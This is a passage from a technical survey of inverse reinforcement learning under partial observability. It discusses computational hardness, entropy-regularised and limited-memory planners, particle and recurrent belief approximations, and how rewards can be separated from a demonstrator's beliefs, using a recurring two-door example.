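The hardness results also imply little about problems in which the rewards stay small while everything else grows. With zero weights and episodes of fixed length, for example, the soft value is T log|A|, with no computation needed. More usefully, *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) proves that an algorithm called SmoothCruiser can estimate an entropy-regularised value to within ε using roughly 1/ε⁴ samples, however many states there are. The algorithm should also work on beliefs, since a simulator can draw an observation and apply Bayes' rule. Its bound is compatible with the hardness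 results because it assumes a fixed amount of regularisation. As the regularisation tends to zero, which is equivalent to κ growing, the bound becomes (1/ε)^log(1/ε), which is not polynomial. A learner studying a fairly random demonstrator over a short effective horizon may therefore have an easier problem than a planner maximising reward.

### Does the learner have to pay this cost?

The learner has to solve the forward problem again at every gradient step. In the ten-decision example, 100 steps would mean updating 73 million values 100 times, which a computer can do. With twenty decisions, the learner would have to update over 10^15 values at every step.

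Deciding whether any policy can reach a target feature expectation is hard for any method. If the only feature is the reward from a difficult planning problem, deciding whether a policy can reach an expectation of c or more means solving that problem. This difficulty doesn't arise with real demonstrations, because the demonstrator's own policy already reaches the target. The hardness of planning therefore shows that the usual algorithm takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't prove that learning from real demonstrations is hard.

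Checking a reward against a policy the learner already has can take much less computation. If the policy has a few memory states, a recursion over pairs of hidden state and memory state gives its feature expectations. For a wider class of compactly described policies, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the expected reward is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, while finding the best such policy is complete for the larger class NP^PP. The PP result applies to exact computation, but a learner can often use an estimate from simulation instead. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, about 18,000 simulated episodes give its mean to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of histories.

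If the learner had the demonstrator's action probabilities, it could find the weights θ without solving the forward problem. The log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between those actions' Q values. The learner can compute the expected features and entropy in each Q value from the demonstrator's policy, so θ is the only unknown.

In the two-door problem, comparing the indicated door with each alternative after one sound gives

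0.7θ_1 − 0.7θ_2 = 4.2

0.85θ_1 + 0.15θ_2 − θ_3 = 1.6.

A third equation compares listening first with opening a door at once:

0.201θ_1 − 0.366θ_2 + 1.166θ_3 = 1.283.

The only solution is θ = (2, −4, −0.5), the true weights, so substituting a candidate into the equations is a quick way to check it.

The probability that the demonstrator chooses each action after a given history is hard to estimate because a learner usually has a limited number of recorded episodes. When there are 20 million possible histories, most of those in the recordings appear only once. The learner then needs to pool similar histories to estimate these probabilities.

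### When a short window of history is enough

The hardness results are about the worst case, and many POMDPs have structure that makes them easier. Golowich and colleagues noticed that in one of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's constructions the agent gets no information about the hidden state, so they assume that every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if any two beliefs that differ by some amount predict observation probabilities that differ by at least γ times that amount. (This γ is not a discount factor.) The sounds in the two-door problem have γ = 0.7. For example, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85 differ by 0.35 and predict a sound from the left with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.745, which differ by 0.245.

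Informative observations gradually make the starting belief irrelevant. The algorithm keeps only the last t actions and observations, assumes a uniform belief just before them and updates it with Bayes' rule. It then runs the backward recursion over these windows instead of over full histories. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the true and approximate beliefs, summed over all S states, is at most

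(1 − γ^4)^t S.

For two doors and γ = 0.7, a window of 20 steps brings this below 0.01. That is longer than a ten-decision problem, so the window doesn't reduce the computation there, but the required length grows only slowly with the horizon.

The resulting planning algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 that is about 10^21, compared with 10^301 for 2^n. No algorithm can do much better under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long satisfiability problems take. It isn't enough for every pair of states to produce different observations, because two mixtures of states may still produce the same distribution of observations.

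Golowich and colleagues prove their guarantee for ordinary values, but it should extend to soft ones. If no Q value changes by more than δ, neither the maximum nor the log-sum-exp changes by more than δ, so errors accumulate no faster than with ordinary values. The effect of a belief error is proportional to the range of later values, which entropy widens by up to log|A| per decision. A slightly longer window offsets this increase, because the belief error shrinks exponentially with the window's length. In the two-door problem, multiplying all the rewards by 220 would add only about 20 steps to the window.

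The soft policy also changes more smoothly in response to errors. If every Q value is within 0.01 of the truth, each action probability is within about 2% of its correct value, whereas an agent that always takes the best action might switch to a different action. These guarantees hold on average over histories, so predictions could still be poor after an unusual sequence of observations.

Anjarlekar and colleagues get a worst-case bound for ordinary discounted values, with an error that also falls exponentially as the window lengthens, but they need a stronger assumption, that every possible observation brings any two beliefs closer together. The two-door problem violates this assumption because someone certain that the prize is on the left and someone certain that it is on the right will never agree, whatever they hear.

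Observability fails when the demonstrator can choose not to look. For example, if the demonstrator can wait in silence, the observation after waiting is the same wherever the prize is, so γ is zero. Assuming observability therefore excludes many problems in which gathering information is a choice, where modelling the demonstrator's beliefs matters most.

A weaker condition covers some of them. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a problem ρ-decodable if a rule can correctly guess the hidden state from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. With two doors, guessing the side of the sound gives ρ = 0.85. The version with waiting also qualifies, because a coin toss after silence gives ρ = 0.5.

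Dobson and colleagues' algorithm works because a run of guesses probably includes a correct one. Three guesses based on sounds are all wrong only 0.3% of the time. If the time of the last correct guess were known, the planner could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Since it isn't known, the planner tracks a probability for each possible time, which takes far less space than storing the full history. For any fixed ρ, this gives an approximately optimal policy in quasipolynomial time. The best ρ is easy to compute, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Their proof covers ordinary planning, and a soft version of the result would need its own proof.

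The running time has 1/ρ in the exponent, so the guarantee is useful only if single observations narrow down the state considerably. Suppose a mechanic tests one part at a time in a car with ten parts, each of which may have failed. The faults can occur in 1,024 combinations, but a test has only two results. No rule for guessing the combination from one result can have a ρ above 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so the exponent contains a factor of at least 512.

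## Approximate methods with limited memory or sampled beliefs

A learner that cannot consider every possible history can assume that the demonstrator remembers little, so that the policy covers only a few situations, or it can keep full beliefs but compute soft values at only a sample of them. Either approximation changes the behaviour the model predicts for given reward weights, and therefore the weights the learner infers.

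In the two-door problem with three decisions, suppose the model's policy depends only on the latest sound and the number of decisions left, and treats left and right alike. After two sounds that disagree, the correct belief is 0.5 for each door, and a demonstrator with perfect recall opens the door the latest sound came from only 27% of the time. The short-memory policy has the same inputs after two matching sounds, so it opens that door 82% of the time in both cases.

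A second sound is then worthless because it only replaces the first. The short-memory model listens again after one sound 42% of the time, compared with 47% with perfect recall. If the learner already knew the door weights, it would have to raise the listening weight to explain demonstrators who remember both sounds.

### Counting visits instead of histories

Djeumou and colleagues published several versions of an algorithm for policies with limited memory between 2021 and 2023. The policy σ(a|z) gives the probability of action a after the latest observation z. To handle a finite-state controller, they add the controller's memory to the state and the observation, so the same equations apply.

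Their problems have no fixed number of decisions. Instead, a discount factor γ gives an event at step t a weight of γ^t. Let μ(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and ν(s,a) the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a there. With their γ of 0.999, μ(s) would be 1,000 for an agent that never left state s.

The feature expectations are Σ ν(s,a) f(s,a), which is linear in the counts. The entropy of the actions given the state is

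−Σ ν(s,a) log( ν(s,a) / μ(s) ),

which is concave. The counts must also obey a flow equation,

μ(s) = μ_0(s) + γ Σ_s' Σ_a P(s|s',a) ν(s',a),

where μ_0 is the starting distribution. It requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.

If the demonstrator could see the state, these linear equations would be enough and the problem would be convex. When the state is hidden, actions can depend on it only through the observation:

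ν(s,a) = μ(s) Σ_z O(z|s) σ(a|z).

This constraint is bilinear, meaning it multiplies two sets of unknowns, μ and σ. It makes the problem nonconvex, as forgetting did for the guard.

In return, the problem stays small. With 3,350 states, 944 observations and four actions, there are about 20,500 variables, however long the episodes last.

### Solving it in small linear steps

The algorithm starts from a policy σ̂ with counts μ̂ and replaces the product in the constraint with a linear approximation:

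ν(s,a) + k(s,a) = μ̂(s) Σ_z O(z|s) σ(a|z) + ( μ(s) − μ̂(s) ) Σ_z O(z|s) σ̂(a|z).

The error in this approximation is the change in the visit count times the change in the action probability. Suppose a state has 10 visits and the agent takes a given action there half the time. If the count and the probability both rise by 10%, their true product is 6.05 and the approximation gives 6.00. If both rise by 1%, the error is 0.0005.

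The slack variables k(s,a) ensure that the approximate constraints always have a solution, and a large penalty β discourages their use. The paper gives the penalty as β times the sum of the slacks, but the slacks at each state sum to zero over the actions, so this penalty would always be zero. The intended penalty is presumably β times the sum of their absolute values.

Djeumou and colleagues also linearise the entropy, which turns each step into a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. After some terms cancel, the objective is

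Σ ν(s,a) [ r(s,a) − log π̂(a|s) ],

where π̂(a|s) is how often the previous policy took action a in state s. An action that it took 10% of the time earns a bonus of 2.3, and one that it took half the time earns 0.7. The bonus doesn't shrink within a step as the action becomes more common, so an unrestricted step could go much too far.

A trust region prevents this by limiting each new action probability to between σ̂/ρ and σ̂ρ. If ρ = 1.01 and the old probability σ̂ is 0.5, the new one must be between 0.495 and 0.505.

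The algorithm then checks the new policy by holding it fixed, solving the flow equations for its true counts and computing the true objective. If the objective is at least as high as before, the algorithm accepts the policy and enlarges the trust region. Otherwise it keeps the old policy and shrinks the region. It stops when the region is very small. Because every accepted policy comes with exact counts, errors in the approximation don't build up from one step to the next.

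*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* reports multiplying or dividing ρ by 1.5. If the code did this literally, a failure on the first step would reduce ρ from 1.01 to 0.67, and no policy could satisfy the bounds. The code presumably rescales the distance of ρ from 1 instead.

An outer loop adjusts the reward weights with the usual gradient steps. Each forward problem starts from the latest policy, which saves time when the weights have changed only slightly.

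### What convergence means here

Djeumou and colleagues take their convergence guarantee from general results on this type of optimisation. For fixed weights, the sequence of policies has convergent subsequences, and the limit of each satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. The full sequence may oscillate between several limits. Under further regularity assumptions, it converges quickly to a local optimum.

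A policy can satisfy the first-order conditions and still be poor. In the guard's problem, this is true of the uniformly random policy from which the algorithm starts. The linear programme at that point assigns every nearby policy the same score, so whether the algorithm ever moves away from the starting policy depends on how the software breaks ties.

The guarantee also covers only the forward problem. The outer loop's gradient is correct if the forward solver finds the best policy, but if the solver finds only a local optimum, the gradient can move the weights in the wrong direction. Even a perfect solver might not find weights that match the demonstrated features, as in the example of the guard with three routes. So there is no proof that the complete algorithm converges to any reward, including the right one.

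### Adding a task specification

The learner may be given part of the task in advance, such as a rule that a robot must avoid gravel until it reaches its goal. Djeumou and colleagues express such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The learned policy must then satisfy the formula with at least a chosen probability λ.

The algorithm imposes this by combining the POMDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the formula. The probability of satisfying the formula then equals the probability of reaching certain target states in the combined problem. Discounted counts would understate this probability, so the algorithm adds a second set of counts without discounting, which roughly doubles the size of the linear programme.

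The requirement is soft, because the learner can miss it and incur a penalty. With the published penalty coefficient of 10, a policy that falls ten percentage points short of λ loses 1 unit from the objective, which the learner may recover through higher reward or entropy.

A specification also changes the meaning of the inferred weights. If the specification already keeps the robot off gravel, the weights don't need to include a penalty for gravel, so they may be misleading in a setting where the specification no longer applies.

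### Sensor noise counted as randomness

The algorithm maximises the entropy of actions given the true state, not given what the demonstrator observed. For a memoryless policy, the first is always at least as large as the second:

H(A|S) ≥ H(A|S,Z) = H(A|Z).

The inequality holds because extra information never raises entropy on average. The equality holds because the policy uses only the observation Z, so the state S gives no further information about the action once Z is known. The gap is the mutual information between action and observation given the state, which measures how much the sensor's errors affect behaviour.

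For example, if a robot always turns when its sensor reports gravel, its actions have zero entropy given its observations. But if the sensor is right 90% of the time, the entropy of its actions on gravel is 0.325 nats given the state, so sensor errors increase the objective.

Conditioning the entropy on the state can badly distort the inferred reward. For the 100 demonstrations of the two-door problem with two decisions, the correct model gives weights of about 2.06 for the correct door, −3.83 for the wrong door and −0.46 for listening. With entropy conditioned on the state and no discounting, the weights are 2.10, +0.45 and +0.62, so the demonstrator appears to like both opening the wrong door and listening.

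Demonstrators who follow the sound still open the wrong door fairly often. After one sound, they open the correct door about 5.2 times as often as the wrong one. The state-based objective treats this ratio as a preference, so it estimates the difference between the two door weights as log 5.2, or 1.65, when the true difference is 6.

Both models fit the same policy to the demonstrations, because only one policy that treats left and right alike can match the three features. The error would appear in a new situation where the demonstrator could see the prize at the last decision. The state-based weights would then predict opening the wrong door 13.5% of the time, while the true weights would predict 0.2%.

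The two entropies agree if the state determines the observation, because the sensor then adds no noise. Otherwise, using the correct entropy requires only a small change to the algorithm. The learner would replace μ and ν in the entropy formula with counts of how often each observation occurs and how often each action follows it. The formula would still be concave, and the same linear steps would work with the extra bilinear constraints.

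### How well the forward solver works

Djeumou and colleagues compared their forward solver with SARSOP, an established solver that computes values at beliefs an optimal agent is likely to reach, and gave each solver an hour per problem. In Maze, an agent that sees only the walls around it has to find the exit. In Intercept, the agent has to catch another player. In Evade and Avoid, it has to reach a destination without being caught or detected.

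| Problem | States | Reward, linear steps | Seconds | Reward, SARSOP | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, memoryless | 17 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Maze, 3 memory states | 49 | 44.98 | 0.6 | | |
| Maze, 10 memory states | 161 | 46.32 | 2.04 | | |
| Intercept, no slipping | 1,321 | 19.83 | 10.28 | 19.83 | 13.71 |
| Intercept, slipping | 1,321 | 19.81 | 13.18 | 19.81 | 81.19 |
| Evade, small, slipping | 2,081 | 96.79 | 26.25 | 95.28 | 3,600 |
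| Avoid, large | 19,797 | 9.72 | 3,503 | none | |
| Evade, large | 36,361 | 94.97 | 3,600 | none | |

In Maze, adding memory recovers most of the lost reward. A policy with ten memory states earns 97% of SARSOP's reward but takes over eight times as long to compute. There is therefore little reason to replace beliefs with limited memory in small problems.

The advantage of linear steps appears in larger problems. When the player in Intercept can slip, running time rises by 492% for SARSOP and by 28% for the linear steps. (The paper's text gives 516% for SARSOP, but the times in its table imply 492%.) The largest version of Evade has 36,361 states and 18,383 observations, and SARSOP found no policy for it within the hour.

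These times are for solving a single forward problem. At an hour per solve, 100 gradient steps on the largest problem would take about four days, though starting each solve from the previous policy should shorten this. The comparison also uses only expected reward, so it doesn't measure how accurately the solver computes the soft policy the learner needs.

### Learning from experts who see more

For the learning experiments, Djeumou and colleagues collected ten demonstrations per problem from each of two experts. One expert saw the full state and followed an optimal policy. The other had the same limited view as the learner and used a controller with 15 memory states. The learner had either one memory state or ten. The researchers scored its policy by the true reward, averaged over 1,000 runs.

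In Maze, the sighted expert earns 48.22 and the other expert earns 47.83, a difference of less than 1%. Yet learning from the sighted expert lowered the learner's performance by 57% without memory and by 18% with ten memory states, because the sighted expert uses information the learner can't observe. Six cells in three corridors look identical from inside, but one corridor leads to the exit and the other two lead to traps. The sighted expert always knows which corridor it is in. A memoryless learner has to behave the same way in all six cells, so it can't copy that expert.

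When the learner also had a specification to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9, its performance hardly depended on which expert it learned from. It also needed only one eighth of the iterations and about a third of the computing time.

But the specification may account for most of this result. In a separate test without demonstrations, the same specification plus the true time penalty gave a reward of 47.83, as good as SARSOP's policy. Maze therefore provides little evidence of how well the method infers rewards once it has a specification.

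The benefit of a specification also varied between problems. In Avoid, the learner failed without a specification and did well with one. In Intercept, a specification made no difference, because the features already captured the task and a memoryless policy was good enough.

The most realistic test used a simulated ground robot in a village with roads, grass and gravel. The model had 3,350 states and 944 observations. The robot could see four grid cells in each direction and identified terrain correctly with probability 0.9. A person gave ten demonstrations by remote control, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel. The learner inferred weights for the three terrains, for time and for reaching the goal.

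The policy learned without a specification drove over gravel, but the policy required to avoid gravel until it reached the goal, with probability at least 0.9, stayed off it. Djeumou and colleagues report a 294% difference in total reward. They write that the learner without the specification did better, but it is clear from the trajectories and the surrounding discussion that they mean the opposite.

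This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the evaluation reward themselves and set it to −30 for gravel, which the person often drove over. A learner that copied the person faithfully would therefore score badly. The specification forbids driving over gravel, which the evaluation penalises most, so the improvement was to be expected.

The two entropies also differ here because the robot's sensor is noisy. The experiments would probably not reveal the resulting errors in the weights, because they score only the learned policies.

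### Soft values at selected beliefs

Point-based methods keep the full belief but compute a linear approximation of the soft value only at selected beliefs. At any other belief, they use the highest of these approximations. They then add beliefs that the agent could reach from the existing ones, starting with those farthest from the current set.

In an ordinary POMDP, the solver needs to store only the best action's value at each belief. Log-sum-exp depends on every action's value, so Delecki and colleagues keep a separate set of alpha vectors for each action. To update a belief, their solver computes every action's Q value at each possible next belief and averages the corresponding alpha vectors, weighted by the soft policy's action probabilities. The averaged vector has the right slope but omits the entropy of the next decision.

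In the two-decision problem, an update at a belief of 0.5 gives listening a value of 0.28, when it should be 0.80. The predicted probability that the agent listens first falls from 75% to 64%. Adding the next decision's entropy to every entry of the averaged vector corrects this. The vector then describes the tangent to the soft value, and the update gives 0.80.

Even with the repair, the approximation is too low at beliefs that the solver did not select, because a convex curve lies above its tangents. At the last decision of the two-door problem, the tangent at 0.85 gives 1.878 for a belief of 0.970, but the true value is 1.916. The error in this example is at most 18d², where d is the distance to the nearest selected belief. If the selected beliefs are 0.05 apart, d is at most 0.025 and the error is at most about 0.01. Such errors can add up over many decisions. Delecki and colleagues prove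 no error bound for their solver and leave its theory to future work.

They tested it on a task close to inverse reinforcement learning. Given an agent's observations and actions, the learner decides which of two known objectives the agent has. It computes a soft policy for each objective, multiplies the probabilities that each policy assigns to the recorded actions, and picks the objective with the higher product.

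One test involved a pedestrian who may or may not care about being hit by a car while crossing a road. A careless pedestrian does best by always walking forward. Under an ordinary planner's values, even when softmax converts them to probabilities, a single hesitation can therefore make carelessness look almost impossible. The soft solver allows for several ways to cross, and it identified the pedestrian's objective more accurately than the ordinary planner for some settings of the temperature λ. It also did better at low temperatures in a test with two possible destinations on a grid. At high temperatures, both methods did no better than guessing.

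In these tests, the agents took random actions half the time and otherwise followed an ordinary planner. The soft solver therefore did well with agents that didn't fit its model exactly. But choosing between two complete objectives is much easier than estimating weights, and a solver could pick the right one even if its soft values were systematically too low.

Delecki and colleagues also tested what happens when the planner's model is wrong. They planned for a tiger problem in which listening is 85% accurate, then lowered the true accuracy to 60%. At the best of 30 temperatures, the soft policy earned up to 22.6 more than the ordinary one. At 90% accuracy, it had no advantage. The result is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that a learner with a wrong observation model would infer the right reward weights.

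### Beliefs made of samples

With many hidden states, computing even one exact belief may require too much computation. A particle filter approximates the belief with a set of guesses about the state, called particles. After each action, it samples a next state for each particle from the transition probabilities. It then weights each particle by the probability of the new observation given that particle's state, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to those weights.

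Random errors in the belief raise the soft value on average, because the soft value is convex in the belief. At the last decision of the two-door problem, the soft value at a belief of 0.5 is 0.294. If the learner represents that belief with ten independent particles, the average estimate is 0.516. With 100 particles, it is about 0.32.

With a single particle, the estimate is 2.081, the same as under the shortcut that assumes the state will soon be visible. One particle always places the prize behind a definite door, so the simulated demonstrator acts as though it knew where the prize was. The learner therefore underestimates the value of a sound. Adding particles gradually removes this error.

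A particle filter can also permanently lose a possibility. If it draws ten particles from a belief of 0.970 that the prize is on the left, all ten will be on the left 74% of the time. Because the prize doesn't move, later sounds from the right cannot bring back any particles on that side. A demonstrator who changed their mind after those sounds would then look irrational to the learner.

Tan and Xu analyse a planner that combines a particle filter with a search over future actions and observations. Its error has several parts, including one from the particles, which shrinks as their number grows, and one from the simulated futures, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations. Searching deeper before using the averaged shortcut reduces the shortcut's error but increases the simulation error, so there is a best depth for a fixed number of simulations.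 Continuous observations add another error because the planner must group similar ones.

Their analysis uses the ordinary maximum instead of log-sum-exp. A soft version would have the same sources of error, plus an upward bias from noise in the simulated Q values. Their guarantee for the particle filter also assumes that the hidden state keeps mixing, so that old errors fade. This assumption fails when the hidden state is fixed, as with a prize that stays behind one door.

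### Letting a network choose what to remember

A recurrent neural network avoids both explicit beliefs and a fixed list of memory states. It keeps a vector m_t and updates it after each step,

m_t = g( m_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t ),

where g is a function that the network learns. A second part of the network uses m_t to compute soft Q values. The learner can train both on simulated episodes for the current reward weights.

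The network's error depends on what m_t leaves out. Suppose that for every history and action, m_t predicts the expected reward to within ε and the probability of any set of next observations to within δ. If later soft values vary over a range R, the error over T decisions is at most

T(ε + δR).

This follows because log-sum-exp never enlarges an error in the Q values. In the two-door problem, a network that remembered only the latest sound would have a large ε. After two conflicting sounds, it would predict a reward of 1.1 for following the second, when the true expected reward is −1.

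The bound is hard to use in practice because it requires checking ε and δ for every history, which the network was meant to avoid. Tan and Xu note that recurrent methods can perform well in experiments, but that their internal states are hard to analyse or interpret as beliefs. A learner can still test whether adding older observations improves predictions made from m_t. If it does, m_t has lost relevant information.

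An alternative is to build more structure into the network. Tan and Xu describe QMDP-net as an approximate Bayes filter followed by QMDP's averaging approximation, with the two trained together. This makes the network's memory more like a belief, but the approximation's errors about the value of information remain.

When the learned summary m_t omits part of the history, the state probabilities given m_t depend on the policy that produced the training episodes, as they did for the pig breeder without records. Two learners with the same network and reward weights could therefore learn different Q values if they explored differently. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) covers this kind of learning, in which an "agent state" such as m_t replaces the belief and the objective includes a regularisation term.

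The reward weights change during inverse reinforcement learning, which can affect what a network learns to remember. When the door weights are close to zero, remembering a sound brings no benefit, so a network trained only on reward may learn to ignore sounds. If the learner doesn't retrain it enough as the weights grow, the model will underestimate the value of listening, and the learner may again mistake careful listening for enjoyment of listening. Training the network to predict observations and features as well would help, because those predictions require remembering the sounds whatever the current weights are.

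## When the learner does not know what the demonstrator saw or believed

So far, the learner has mostly known what the demonstrator heard and how much the demonstrator trusted it. In practice, the learner may know neither, and must then either make assumptions about the demonstrator's information or estimate it together with the reward.

### Assuming that the demonstrator can see

The easiest assumption is that the demonstrator saw the true state. In the two-door problem with two decisions, a model that makes this assumption gives listening first a probability of 0.396 under the true weights, but the correct probability is 0.751. If the learner keeps the door weights fixed, it must raise the listening weight from −0.5 to +0.83 to predict 0.751.

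That corrects one prediction but leaves others badly wrong. The adjusted model predicts that demonstrators open the wrong door in about 0.2% of episodes, but they do so in about 23%. Fitting all three weights to the 100 demonstrations used earlier gives 2.28 for the correct door, 1.23 for the wrong door and 0.92 for listening. These weights reproduce all the feature rates, but they assign a positive reward to opening the wrong door. If the doors were glass, the fitted weights would predict a wrong choice 22% of the time at the last decision, compared with 0.2% under the true weights.

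A learner that has recorded the sounds can test the assumption that the demonstrator sees the prize before fitting anything. For a given prize location, sounds should not affect the choices of a demonstrator who can see the prize. But when the prize is on the left, the demonstrator opens the left door at the second decision 82% of the time after a sound from the left and 1% of the time after a sound from the right. No reward that depends only on the true state and the action can explain this difference.

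### Different rewards with the same behaviour

Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator relies on sounds, but not how reliable the demonstrator thinks they are. At the last decision, the log-odds of opening the likelier door over the other are

(θ_1 − θ_2)(2b − 1),

where b is the demonstrator's belief in the likelier door. A reward gap of 6 and a belief of 0.85 give log-odds of 4.2. A gap of 12 and a belief of 0.675 give 4.2 as well. The demonstrator may care moderately about the prize and trust the sound, or care a lot and trust it less.

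With only two decisions, every row of this table predicts exactly the same probability for every action after every history. Even the first decision therefore can't distinguish the rows, although one might expect a sound to be worth more to someone who trusts it.

| Accuracy the demonstrator assumes | Correct door | Wrong door | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.1 | −3.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.85 | 2 | −4 | −0.5 |
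| 0.675 | 5 | −7 | −0.5 |
| 0.55 | 20 | −22 | −0.5 |

To see why, write G for the gap θ_1 − θ_2 and q for the assumed accuracy. Opening a door that has probability b has the value

(θ_1 + θ_2)/2 + G(b − ½).

Before any sound, b is ½, so only the average of the two door weights matters, and it is −1 in every row. After one sound, the belief in the indicated door is q, so the two doors have values of −1 ± G(q − ½). Every row has G(2q − 1) = 4.2, which makes these values 1.1 and −3.1. The soft value after a sound and the value of listening are therefore the same in every row. A demonstrator who trusts the sound less (lower q) values listening just as much if G is correspondingly larger.

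The behaviour is thus compatible with any gap G of at least 4.2, as long as q = ½ + 2.1/G. The learner can still conclude that the listening weight is −0.5 and that the correct door is worth at least 4.2 more than the wrong one, but it cannot put an upper limit on the gap. The policy has only three independent probabilities, because left and right are mirror images, while the learner has four unknowns. Fixing the accuracy leaves three unknowns and makes the weights unique.

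*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) calls the task of finding both the reward and the assumed dynamics ill-posed in general, but solvable if the model is constrained enough. The table supports both parts of that claim. It also shows that more episodes of the same kind may not help, because the rows would agree on those too.

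Their predictions differ in new situations. With glass doors, the demonstrator would listen at the last decision 7.6% of the time under the weights in the second row and 0.4% of the time under those in the third. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why economists in particular care about such predictions. In one of its examples, researchers used a model of Danish car ownership to predict the effects of cutting the tax on new cars, because past tax rates had varied too little to show those effects directly. Such a prediction requires separating what people want from the circumstances in which they chose.

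The survey also describes a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, and tentatively identifies it as the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. The survey reports that the model improved global route quality by 16–24%. The same ambiguity could arise in the trip data, because a driver who doesn't know about a shortcut leaves the same record as one who dislikes it, although only the first would welcome the suggestion.

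### Records that separate rewards from beliefs

The most direct remedy is to give the demonstrator information whose reliability the learner knows. Suppose the learner tells the demonstrator that the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.7, and allows a single decision. The demonstrator's trust in sounds then no longer matters. It opens the left door 63% of the time with the weights in the second row of the table, and 86% of the time with those in the third row. About 28 such choices would give an 80% chance of telling the two sets of weights apart at the 5% significance level. This assumes that the demonstrator believes the stated probability.

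A third decision also helps, because a second sound changes the belief by an amount that depends on the assumed accuracy. Two matching sounds give a belief of 0.970 if the demonstrator thinks each is 85% accurate, and 0.812 if it thinks each is 67.5% accurate. With gaps of 6 and 12, respectively, these beliefs give log-odds of 5.6 and 7.5, so the two explanations no longer make the same prediction.

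The difference is easiest to see at the last decision, after two matching sounds, where the demonstrator listens again with probability 8.9% in the second row and 3.8% in the third. The learner would need about 190 records of that decision for the same 80% chance, and fewer than a third of episodes reach it. The learner also has to assume that the demonstrator combines sounds by Bayes' rule, because the ambiguity would return if the demonstrator gave the second sound too little weight.

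Varying the sensor works in a similar way. If the demonstrator has a sensor whose accuracy it knows in some episodes, the learner can estimate the reward from those episodes and then use that reward to infer how much the demonstrator trusts the other sensor.

By checking where the prize was, the learner can establish that the sounds are right 85% of the time, but the demonstrator may assume a different accuracy. Suppose the true gap is 6 and the demonstrator assumes an accuracy of 0.7. Its log-odds of choosing the side a sound indicates are then 2.4. A learner that assumes 0.85 will infer a gap of 3.4, and with two decisions its model will fit perfectly, so the fit will not reveal the mistake.

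### When nobody recorded the sounds

Sometimes the learner can see the prize and the demonstrator's actions but doesn't know what the demonstrator heard. An economist who cannot see the random terms in a person's rewards has a similar problem.

To find the likelihood of the recorded actions, the learner has to add up everything the demonstrator might have heard:

Σ_O Π_t O(o_t|s_t,a_(t−1)) P(a_t|h_t),

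where the sum is over observation sequences. (The transition probabilities are a constant factor here, because the learner knows them.) For example, the probability of opening the wrong door after one sound is 0.15 × 0.822 + 0.85 × 0.012, or about 0.134. The first term covers demonstrators whom the sound misled, and the second covers those who heard the right sound and ignored it.

The learner can keep a running total for each belief the demonstrator might hold, instead of listing every sequence. This is the standard calculation for a hidden Markov model, with the belief as the hidden variable. As before, it saves work only if different sequences lead to the same belief.

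Because of the sum, the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the weights. For example, the learner might use only the episodes in which the demonstrator hears one sound and then opens a door at the last decision. In these episodes, the demonstrator finds the prize 84.0% of the time with a gap of 6, and 85% of the time with an infinite gap, which makes it always follow the sound. So as the gap grows, the log-likelihood of these episodes reaches a peak, falls slightly and then levels off. A concave function cannot do this, because once it starts to fall it has to keep falling at least as fast. An algorithm that starts on the flat part will hardly move, and in larger problems there may be several peaks.

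The learner also needs far more data when the sounds are missing. Suppose it is testing whether a demonstrator with a gap of 6 always follows the sound. With the sounds recorded, about 110 choices give an 80% chance of seeing at least one that goes against the sound, which is enough to show that the demonstrator does not always follow it. Without them, the learner must distinguish 84.0% from 85%, which takes about 9,700 choices for the same chance of success in a test at the 5% level.

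### Filling in what the demonstrator heard

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the usual way to fit a model with missing data. It alternates between using the current weights to calculate how probable each possible missing observation is, given what the learner recorded, and refitting the weights with each possible completed record counted in proportion to its probability.

Suppose 100 demonstrators each open a door after one unrecorded sound, and 84 of them find the prize. The learner is given that sounds are 85% accurate, and it starts with a gap G of zero, which makes the choice of door independent of the sound. It therefore estimates that 85% of the 84 successful demonstrators heard the correct door and 15% of the other 16 heard the wrong one, so that 73.8 of the 100 followed the sound. Setting 0.7G equal to log(0.738/0.262) gives a new gap of 1.5.

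With this gap, the learner assigns a higher probability to the sound having misled the people who chose wrongly, so its estimate of the number who followed the sound rises to 84.4 and the gap rises to 2.4. The gap reaches 3.0 in the next round and eventually settles at 6.05. Convergence is slow, and near the end each round removes only about 5% of the remaining error in the estimated rate of following the sound.

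The result is also sensitive to chance. If 85 or more of the 100 had found the prize, no finite gap would fit best. With a true gap of 6, this happens over 40% of the time. A penalty on large weights would again keep the estimate finite, but the penalty would then determine its size.

Daptardar and colleagues use a quicker method, which assumes that the demonstrator received the most probable observation in each true state. In this example, the learner assumes that every sound was correct. The 16 people who opened the wrong door then all appear to have ignored good evidence, and the learner infers a gap of 2.4 instead of 6. The error should be smaller when observations are precise, because the most probable observation is then close to the actual one.

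If there are too many possible sequences to add up, the learner can draw a sample of them. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, do this with 50 samples at a time. Given the current parameters, they draw sequences of observations and beliefs that could have accompanied the recorded states and actions. They then look for parameters that maximise

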